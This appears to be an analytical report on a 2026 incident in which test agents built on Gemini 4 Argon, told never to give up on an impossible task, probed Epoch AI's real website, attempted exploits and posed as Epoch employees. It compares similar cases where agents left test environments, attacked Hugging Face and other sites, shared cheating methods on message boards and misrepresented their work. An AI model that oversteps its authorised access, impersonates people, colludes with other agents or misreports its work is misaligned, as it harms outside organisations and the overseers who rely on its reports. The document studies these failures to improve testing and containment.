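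凤凰网 quotes none of the agents' reasoning and doesn't say how many stopped or reported failure. The second omission matters because the two reported totals, 40 agents and 80, lead to different conclusions. If there were 80 and only 40 probed the live site, then half of them received the order never to give up and still left Epoch's systems alone, so the order alone was not enough to make an agent attack. If there were 40 and all of them probed the site, then the set-up pushed agents very strongly towards attacking, and their behaviour would offer little or no evidence that Argon could resist it.

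The agents' reasoning would help too, although it might not reveal what they intended. *Why do models task game* found that models that misrepresented their work often wrote nothing beforehand about deceiving anyone. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done", followed by a misleading summary. The study leaves open how much of this is intentional and how much is a habit that produces the same result. An agent that posed as an Epoch employee might likewise have written only that it would now contact the staff. If it had written that the staff would be more helpful if they took it for a colleague, there would be much less doubt that it intended to deceive them.

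### Obedience or misalignment

One defense of Argon against the charge of misalignment is that the agents did what Trajectory Labs asked. The firm told them to get something and never stop trying, and it seems to have said little about which methods were acceptable. On this view, the fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions.

Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes an exercise at Armadin, a security startup, in which an agent had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agent tried to break out of the virtual machine that hosted the exercise because it reasoned that the flag might be on the underlying system. Evan Peña, an Armadin co-founder, told Axios that the company had to learn to add guardrails, context and rules of engagement, which define what an agent may attack.

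Missing rules also played a part in an incident at Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Claude attacked real systems during a similar exercise because it took them to be part of the game. The prompt described an environment without internet access and set no limits on what Claude could access. The institute still classed the case as unauthorised, and likened it to an OpenAI case in which a model continued after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

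Armadin's agent and Claude had both been told to hack something, and they misjudged where the exercise ended. Trajectory Labs had only asked its agents to look something up. It says it never told them to break into a website or pose as staff, and a person given the same task would not normally think either was allowed. If a manager tells an assistant never to give up on getting a document from another company, the assistant may phone the company every day, but can't fairly blame the instruction for a decision to try guessing the company's passwords.

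The agents also had less reason than Claude to think that nothing was real. Trajectory Labs had asked about a real benchmark, and the agents had a working internet connection. Some later noticed that they were on a copy and went looking for the original, so they could tell the two apart. They might still have believed that the whole episode was a test, but that belief doesn't always make a model behave better. According to the reader's comment on the Gemini post, it sometimes made those earlier models act less safely. In one example, the model reasoned, roughly, that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass.

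The instruction to keep trying probably explains much of the agents' persistence, including their repeated returns to epoch.ai. It explains the false identities less well, because an agent that wants an answer from Epoch's staff can simply ask for one. At the very least, Argon put the instruction ahead of limits that most people would have taken for granted.

The distinction matters mainly because it affects who can fix the problem. If the agents attacked only because of the extreme order, customers could avoid most of the danger by writing more careful instructions. If they would also have attacked after an ordinary request, Google would have to change the model or its safeguards. Google has some work to do in either case, since it can't expect every customer to know that telling an agent to "never give up" is risky.

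### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Trajectory Labs could test these explanations by rerunning the experiment and changing one thing at a time. The table lists five possible changes and what each result would suggest about the explanations.

| Change | If the attacks mostly stop | If the attacks continue |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the order never to give up | The order caused most of them | The agents attack without being pushed |
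| Make the official answer publicly available | The agents attack only when honest methods fail | The agents attack even when they have no need to |
| Forbid break-ins and false identities | The agents follow limits that somebody states | The agents disobey a direct instruction |
| Tell the agents that they may report failure | They lacked an acceptable way to finish | They prefer breaking limits to reporting failure |
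| Give another developer's model the same task | The problem is largely Argon's | Other models share the problem |

Leaving out the order would be the most useful first test, because it directly tests the claim that the agents were only obeying. If Argon attacked even when forbidden to, that would be the most serious evidence against it. Anthropic's experience with its impossible tasks gives some reason to expect that a clear instruction not to attack would help, but its models were cheating on programming work, and a different model might respond differently.

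The comparison with another developer's model would probably show that Argon is not the only model that carries out attacks nobody requested. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* reports such attacks by agents built on several developers' publicly available models. The comparison would therefore be useful mainly for testing whether Argon does this more often than competing models under identical conditions.

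凤凰网 mentions no comparison of this kind. The reported changes that Trajectory Labs made between rounds were all to the agents' surroundings, and they show that the agents adapted to new obstacles. No round is known to have used a milder instruction, so the changes can't show what the agents would have done with one.

The experiments would not need to be very large. Suppose half the agents attack when they have the order and a fifth attack without it. With 40 agents in each group, that would be 20 attackers against 8, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. To reliably detect a smaller effect, such as a fall from 50% to 40%, a tester would need nearly 400 agents in each group.

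Those figures are based on the assumption that each agent decides independently, so the tester would have to stop the agents from sharing a message board. Otherwise, one inventive agent in the first group could teach the others, and the tester might attribute to the order a difference that came from that one agent's idea. Trajectory Labs could allow the board in a separate set of runs to measure its effect.

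### Google's tests and the question of a response

Google tested Argon for this kind of behaviour. Part of the alignment assessment in its safety report covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. Overreach, which usually means doing more than the user has authorised, is the closest of the three to what happened at Epoch.

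The report puts this assessment under loss of control and deals separately with misuse, where the main concern is a customer who wants to cause harm. The October events also fit under loss of control, because Trajectory Labs did not want to damage Epoch and the agents chose the break-in attempts and false identities themselves.

The rate of overreach in a developer's own tests can depend on the instructions the model receives. A model could stay within its authority almost every time a customer asks for ordinary programming help and still go badly wrong when told never to stop. A low rate in Google's tests would therefore be compatible with the October events. Checking whether Google had underestimated the problem would require comparing its results with Trajectory Labs' under similar instructions.

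In a comment on the Gemini post, the reader said that Gemini 3.1 produced more scheming-related reasoning than versions 3.0 and 2.5, and asked whether this meant that the model was less well aligned, was better at noticing opportunities, or was playing a role. The same question applies to Argon, since a more capable agent will find more ways round a restriction even if it is no more willing than its predecessors to look for them.

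*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains Google's general approach. Google published the post on 13 October, the day of the wider release and a month before Epoch published its incident report, so it can't be a reply to the report. 凤凰网's article of 17 November includes no comment from Google.

Google may hold a third set of records, because every request the agents made to Argon through the API passed through its systems. Depending on how much it keeps and what its agreement with Trajectory Labs allows, Google might be able to confirm which model the agents were using, which Epoch has not independently verified. It could also check whether the safeguards flagged or blocked anything during the three hours when the agents were writing to Epoch's staff.

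## Data access, consent and disclosure

Google's records could help identify the model, but only Epoch AI could check its own systems for stolen data. Epoch AI reported that "no private data was accessed." That is probably true, but agents can waste people's time and use their names without obtaining any private data.

### The basis of Epoch's finding

Epoch's summary doesn't list the systems it checked or the records it used, and 凤凰网 doesn't describe the check either. The web server's log is the obvious place to start, since it typically records each request and the server's response. A script can set aside the errors and the requests that returned public pages, and a person can inspect the rest. If those two groups made up 95% of the 36,411 requests reported for the first day, about 1,800 would remain, which would take one person roughly two working days to inspect at half a minute each.

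Most of what epoch.ai serves is public, including its data on AI models, data centres, chip sales, companies and opinion polls, as well as its reports and podcast. An agent that copied all of this public material would have taken nothing private. Epoch's private data presumably includes staff accounts, unpublished work and the FrontierMath answers it holds back.

Organisations usually keep such things on systems separate from their public websites. This makes the finding more plausible, since even an agent that had taken over the website might have found little there. But it also means the website's log is not enough to prove the finding. An agent that had tricked somebody out of a password could have used it on a file store or an email account, where its visit would have looked like a colleague's. To rule that out, Epoch would have had to check those systems' login records and ask its staff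 what they had written back to the agents.

Trajectory Labs' transcripts could provide a further check. A language model can only use text it is given, so if an agent had read a private file, the contents should appear in its transcript. 凤凰网's account of the firm's report describes one successful use of stolen credentials, on the deliberately vulnerable version of the site, and none on the live one. The firm was already admitting to embarrassing mistakes, and hiding a break-in that Epoch might find in its own logs would have been very risky. This is a good reason to believe Epoch, whether or not Epoch has seen the transcripts.

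Investigators without the victims' own logs have worded their findings more cautiously. Cable and colleagues wrote that they had "so far" found no agent reaching non-public information "in these datasets". For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours studying agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. With only public information, they could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data, because some of the agents' tactics had left records erased or inaccessible.

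Even a perfect check would not measure how much time Epoch's staff spent on the incident. They had to read the messages, check for successful attacks, reach an arrangement with Trajectory Labs and write a public report. 凤凰网 mentions no offer from the firm to pay for any of this work.

The finding doesn't cover the use of employees' names either. An agent that signed a message with a name from a public staff page did not access private data by doing so. The employee still has good reason to object, because if the agent had sent the same message to a journalist or a funder, the recipient might have blamed the employee.

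### The identification of the model

In its summary, Epoch named the testing company but no model, referring only to "agents". According to GeekWeek, it has not independently verified which models took part. The headlines about Gemini rely on Trajectory Labs' statement that the model was Gemini 4 Argon.

The firm's word is good evidence, particularly as the firm seeks work from the large AI developers and was unlikely to gain by embarrassing one of them. The identification is more likely to be incomplete than false, because agent software often gives side jobs, such as summarising a long web page, to a cheaper model. Argon could therefore have directed the agents while another model wrote some of the text.

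Trajectory Labs could largely settle which model was used by giving Epoch a list of its API requests, with the model's name and version on each. This wouldn't reveal much about the firm's methods. If the identification turned out to be wrong, most of the conclusions about Google would no longer hold, but Epoch's account of what happened to its website would be unaffected.

### Testing without consent

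Trajectory Labs admitted that it had run the experiment without Epoch's consent. The firm was testing whether agents would break limits to get answers, and it had sent them to find answers that only Epoch could hold, so Epoch was the most likely victim if they did. It therefore needed Epoch's consent for that behaviour, even if it didn't expect to see it and had only asked the agents to look something up on a public website, which nobody needs permission to do.

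A company that hires people to attack its website normally agrees with them in advance which systems they may attack, when, and whom to phone if something breaks. If Epoch had been asked first, it could have warned its staff to expect strange messages and requested the tester's network addresses to tell the test from a real attack. It would also have known whom to ask to stop the test. Instead, it had to deal with a possible attacker overnight.

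In many countries, consent also distinguishes a security test from the crime of unauthorised access. It is much less clear whether a tester commits that crime when an agent chooses the attack, because the offence usually requires intent and Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to break in.

The people who read the agents' messages also became unwitting participants in a study of how AI models behave. A university researcher would normally need an ethics committee's approval to send strangers false messages, but a private company often doesn't. Trajectory Labs had not planned the exchange, and Epoch had opened the hotline. But once Trajectory Labs had released persistent agents onto a real organisation's website, it could no longer choose who would have to deal with them.

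### Relying on the model's own safeguards

Trajectory Labs also admitted that it had depended too much on the model's built-in protections without adding any of its own. This is close to circular, because an alignment evaluation is supposed to find out whether a model behaves properly, and the firm was counting on the model to behave properly to keep the evaluation safe. Any failure would happen on somebody else's website.

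Google doesn't rely only on its models behaving well. Its safety report covers filters, monitoring and AI control, which means measures to limit the damage if a model does not behave as intended. Testers who reach Argon through the API can benefit from Google's filters, but they still have to control their own machines and networks.

Trajectory Labs could have used simple protections, such as a program that paused any agent sending a database command to an outside website, or a staff member who watched the first run and stopped it when the agents began looking for passwords. 凤凰网 doesn't report when the firm noticed the agents' behavior. The agents were active for at least three hours after Epoch opened the hotline, so either nobody at the firm was watching closely or somebody was and let them continue.

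### Why the test may have looked safe

On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. By the end of the month, a great many people could have pointed an Argon agent at epoch.ai, so a few dozen more agents may not have seemed to add much danger. It would also have been natural to assume that a model Google sold to the public was safe enough to test.

This reasoning is flawed because a model's release is evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and Trajectory Labs was deliberately creating unusual conditions, with an impossible task and a repeated order never to give up. A model that is safe in ordinary use could still harm outsiders during such a test.

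The task also seemed harmless, because Trajectory Labs had asked only for the answers to some mathematics problems. A tester who sets a hacking exercise expects attacks and has an obvious reason to contain them, although containment sometimes fails. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise against a fictional company whose name happened to match a real domain. The environment had internet access, and in a handful of runs the models tried to get into the real domain. But an agent's methods depend on the obstacles to its goal, and here the obstacle appeared to be a website that didn't publish what the agent was looking for.

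The firm now advises other testers to use fully isolated sandboxes even if the model is public and the test is unrelated to cybersecurity. Those two features probably made its own test look harmless.

### From the first notice to the press

Trajectory Labs first notified Epoch fairly quickly, on the morning after the hotline exchange. 凤凰网 doesn't say how soon the firm told Epoch about the agents' later returns to epoch.ai.

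GeekWeek reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. The timing is a little odd, because the firm had continued after its agents first attacked a real website, and again after they reached it a second time, but stopped after a round in which they could not reach anybody. It would have been better to stop on the first morning. The firm may have decided that the results taken together were too worrying, or it may have had what it needed from the test.

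Trajectory Labs published an account of what went wrong, as AISI did after its own agents misbehaved in July. 凤凰网 summarised the firm's report on 17 November, and by the next day GeekWeek had also cited Epoch's statement about the models. If the first probing happened after 20 October, the public learned of it within four weeks. By comparison, TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* covers incidents from May that became public only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them.

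Press coverage on 17 November included some mistakes. A brief on the Chinese technology site DoNews dated the test to November, whereas Epoch puts all three events in October. The brief also described all 487 messages as disguised, a claim 凤凰网's fuller account does not make. It placed the attempts to get past a CAPTCHA within the three hours of hotline traffic, while 凤凰网 mentions them later, alongside the agents' message board. DoNews states that an AI model generated the brief automatically.

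The technology site IT Home wrote the article that 凤凰网 carried on a platform for outside contributors. The article opens by saying that the agents repeatedly used unauthorised means to access a real organisation's systems, which a reader could take to mean that they broke in. Epoch's title refers only to "attempted exploits". The article also presents the model's identity as settled and omits Epoch's reservation, which GeekWeek included.

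### The remedies and the price of isolation

Epoch's known remedies were opening the hotline, agreeing to the use of a copy and making the events public. Epoch announced no further measures in its summary. Trajectory Labs has advised other testers to isolate their agents. It says the industry has no common safety standards for experiments of this kind, and it has begun drafting standards and recommendations.

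The standards' value will depend on details the firm hasn't settled, such as who has to watch a test, what should stop it and how soon the tester must warn anyone its agents reach. The firm is small and can't impose the standards on its competitors, but AI developers that hire such firms could write them into their contracts.

Isolation reduces realism because agents may recognise a sealed copy, as some did here. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's safety report has a section on evaluation awareness, which is when models notice that they are being tested.

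A tester can't solve the problem just by leaving out the agents that noticed they were working on a copy. Suppose 40 agents work on a copy and 10 recognise it. Those 10 probably explored the most, and they may also be the most inclined to attack. If 8 of them attack, along with 6 of the other 30, the overall rate is 35%. A tester who counted only the unaware agents would report 20%, which would be much too low if the 8 would also have attacked the real site.

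Even so, this test would have lost little by being isolated. An attempt to break into a convincing copy of a website is nearly as informative as an attempt on the original, and Trajectory Labs could observe misbehaviour in the offline round without exposing anyone to it.

The rest of the internet is harder to simulate, and a sealed test will miss routes that its designers did not foresee. Few testers would have thought to include the outside service that one agent used to fetch Epoch's pages. Consent from Epoch would not have made an open connection safe, because an agent with internet access can also reach systems that belong to others. The operator of that outside service had not agreed to take part.

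A sealed copy also has no real staff to deceive. A tester could use volunteers in their place, who would know that AI agents may write to them but not when or under what names. The volunteers could answer through a contact form inside the sandbox, and the tester would still learn whether the agents lied and whether anyone believed them.

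## Comparison with other agent incidents of 2026

Before Trajectory Labs' agents reached epoch.ai, other agents had left their test environments and acted against real organisations, and some had done more damage. The published accounts of these cases are hard to compare because some writers could read the agents' transcripts, others saw only a fraction of the agents' web traffic, and several were reporting on their own mistakes.

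### Reports from testers

The closest parallel is a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July. AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

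Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for Sol (3%) and none of 44 for the other five models. These percentages are less exact than they look because the nine runs weren't independent. AISI traced most of the actions to one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

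AISI's case also suggests that impossible tasks do not fully explain agents' misbehavior. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

The other tester is Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities for AI developers. In May it ran an exercise in which Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies, using public information and guessed credentials, according to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026). Google called this "mistaken identity", because the model had taken the sites for part of the exercise. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model stopped all three times and "acted appropriately",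 according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge and The Wall Street Journal.

Mistaken identity is a plausible explanation of the attacks, since the model was taking part in a hacking test and misjudged where the test ended. Google also gave it as the reason for not disclosing the case, which it didn't regard as misalignment. That is less convincing, because a company whose website a model has entered has the same problem whatever the model believed, and outsiders have only Google's word that the model stopped. TechSpot complained in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed security lapse until the story came out, a record that evidently owed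 something to its silence.

Irregular published its own account of an incident that affected several customers, without naming Google. It said it had left internet access on by mistake, and that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Some models extracted credentials and reached a production database, going well beyond guessing a password and stopping. Both accounts may be accurate, because models from more than one developer attacked the real domain. Irregular thought the incident revealed little about any particular model, since the domain lacked common security measures and most leading models could have broken into it.

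### An outside investigation

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, is the best documented of these cases. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of the agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They ran their own code on its servers.

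ExploitGym unintentionally contained some impossible tasks, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. According to METR, they believed that the board's research into cheating would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

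The investigation had limits too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said this hadn't affected anything important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to models. There was too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". They also admitted considering whether such a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

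OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, which covers the company's report, says that OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and in the process cleared the agents' message board, which its response team didn't know existed. By 8 July the agents had set up another one.

### Traces on the public internet

Transluce, an AI research organisation, had much less evidence to work with. With researchers from several other institutions, it searched the public records of a web security service and a Portuguese web archive for requests that agents had sent through them. They found that on 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude SQL injection attempt that failed. The data the agents were looking for matches a question in a Google web-search benchmark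 about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students who reported racial harassment or bullying.

Agents apparently looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911 sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, and 13 of the requests contained attacks. Cable and colleagues had earlier described similar attempts against a university's digital library, a public data service and an Australian health institute. In those three cases, the agents turned to hacking after ordinary ways of getting the data had failed.

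The researchers saw none of these attacks succeed, and they did not have the agents' instructions or reasoning. They linked two of the three earlier cases to agents that OpenAI had acknowledged as its own, but would not confidently attribute the Canadian case.

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, but none were processed, according to a New York Times story that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog.

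### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Task | Intended internet access | Who noticed | When the affected party was told | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October | Get official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems | Yes | Epoch | The morning after the first event | Staff time; no private data accessed |
| AISI's test, July | Cybersecurity challenge | Yes | AISI's security team | GitHub within about nine days of discovery | None found |
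| Gemini in Irregular's test, May | Hacking exercise | Apparently not | Unclear | Unclear; public after about four months | A model entered three companies' websites |
| Hugging Face, July | Hacking benchmark | Apparently only a store of software packages | Unclear | Unclear | Agents ran their own code on the company's servers |
| US Department of Education, June | Apparently a search for school statistics | Unclear | Outside researchers | After 100 days | No effect on services, according to the department |

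AISI told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, about the incident at most nine days after discovering it on 28 July. It did so before publishing its account, which the Institute for Security and Technology was already discussing on 6 August.

Trajectory Labs was relatively quick to disclose the incident, but Epoch had caught the agents itself, so the firm could hardly have kept it quiet for long. Among the cases with known dates, the Department of Education waited longest for a warning, because the people who eventually warned it had no connection to the agents and found the requests in an archive months later.

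### What sets the Epoch case apart

According to Trajectory Labs, which ran the test, the agents that visited Epoch's website used a model anyone could buy, with its ordinary safeguards on. No other case in the table is known to have involved a released model with those safeguards on. AISI had switched off some of the developers' filters, so it could fairly say that its conditions did not reflect how the public gets these models. OpenAI's agents ran partly on an internal model, and Irregular tests models before their release. Trajectory Labs can't argue that its model was unavailable to the public or had its safeguards removed, although few customers would repeat an order never to give up as insistently as it did.

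The task given to Trajectory Labs' agents is less distinctive than it first appears. AISI, Irregular and OpenAI had all set their agents hacking problems, and an agent that has spent hours attacking a simulated target may well continue attacking when it meets a real one. Trajectory Labs' agents had no such encouragement, but the agents searching for school statistics and old divorce records apparently didn't either, and they tried some of the same things. Those cases weaken the argument that only an extreme instruction could turn a search for information into an attack, but they don't refute it, because the agents' instructions are unknown and may also have told them to persist.

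Epoch also invited the agents to write to it. In AISI's case, an agent contacted the open-source maintainer uninvited and under invented identities. The hotline messages are therefore unusual evidence of how agents behave when they have an honest way to ask.

In other respects the case was fairly typical. Agents faced impossible or apparently impossible tasks at Trajectory Labs, OpenAI and AISI, though only Trajectory Labs set them on purpose. In all three cases the agents also found ways to share information with one another. Testers who want to keep agents independent should probably treat any shared storage as a means of communication.

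### Incident counts and rates

The number of these cases doesn't by itself show that agents are attacking websites more and more often, or that one developer's models are worse than another's. Either conclusion would require knowing how often incidents happen relative to the opportunities for them, and no public source records how many tasks agents carry out or how many of those give them a chance to misbehave.

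The number of incidents depends on how they are grouped and defined. AISI's test produced 19 actions in 10 runs, but the AI Incident Database lists them all under one entry, *Incident 1633*. Epoch counts three events from one tester's experiment. Irregular says that several public disclosures by its customers refer to a single underlying issue, so a list with one entry per announcement would count it several times. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly causes harm, which, read strictly, might exclude most failed break-ins. The paper notes that reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect near-misses as well as accidents. Under that rule, nearly everything in the table would qualify.

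People also find more incidents when they look for them. According to Willison, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched for rogue OpenAI agents after other organisations had reported them, and found that some had edited its wikis. Security specialists told Axios in August that agents going beyond their test environments was nothing new, which suggests that many earlier cases never became public. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported cases of their own by then. A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse on a list of incidents than one that does neither.

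When the number of agents is known, the share that attacked can be calculated, but it depends heavily on which agents are counted. About 58% of the agents on OpenAI's message board attacked Hugging Face (700 of 1,200). Among agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, the share was over 90%. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in all, which would be consistent with METR's "tens of thousands", about 2% of them attacked. The 90% figure is relevant to predicting what agents do once their peers are attacking, and the 2% figure to deciding whether to launch a similar experiment.

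The conditions can matter even more. Agents took unsanctioned action in 8% of AISI's runs, more than 800 times the upper limit that Irregular gave for its simulations. The ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous AISI's models were, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and a faulty prompt had pushed some of them to look beyond the test. The incident that Irregular described in most detail depended on a model happening to visit one particular domain.

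Measuring cheating in a fixed set of scenarios avoids much of this trouble, because the tester knows the number of runs and can give every model the same conditions. The resulting rates are good evidence about which models cheat more on that test, but ordinary customers give agents a different mix of tasks. For example, model A might cheat on many impossible tasks and almost never on ordinary ones, while model B's cheating rate might depend less on the kind of task. The figures below are invented.

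| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats on impossible tasks | 40% | 10% |
| Cheats on ordinary tasks | 1% | 3% |
| Overall rate if half the tasks are impossible | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| Overall rate if 2% of the tasks are impossible | 1.8% | 3.1% |

A tester who made half the tasks impossible would correctly report that A cheats three times as often as B on those tasks, while a customer whose tasks were nearly all possible would find, also correctly, that B cheats more. To predict behaviour in real use, a tester needs to know how often customers' agents get stuck, which the models' developers can find out more easily than an outside firm can.

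Cheating also differs from attacking outsiders. An agent can secretly rewrite the checks on its own program without harming anyone else's website, and one that never does this might still guess a stranger's password. A rate that combines several kinds of cheating therefore can't be used to estimate how many organisations should expect an attack like the one on Epoch's website. AISI was similarly cautious about its own result, writing that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".
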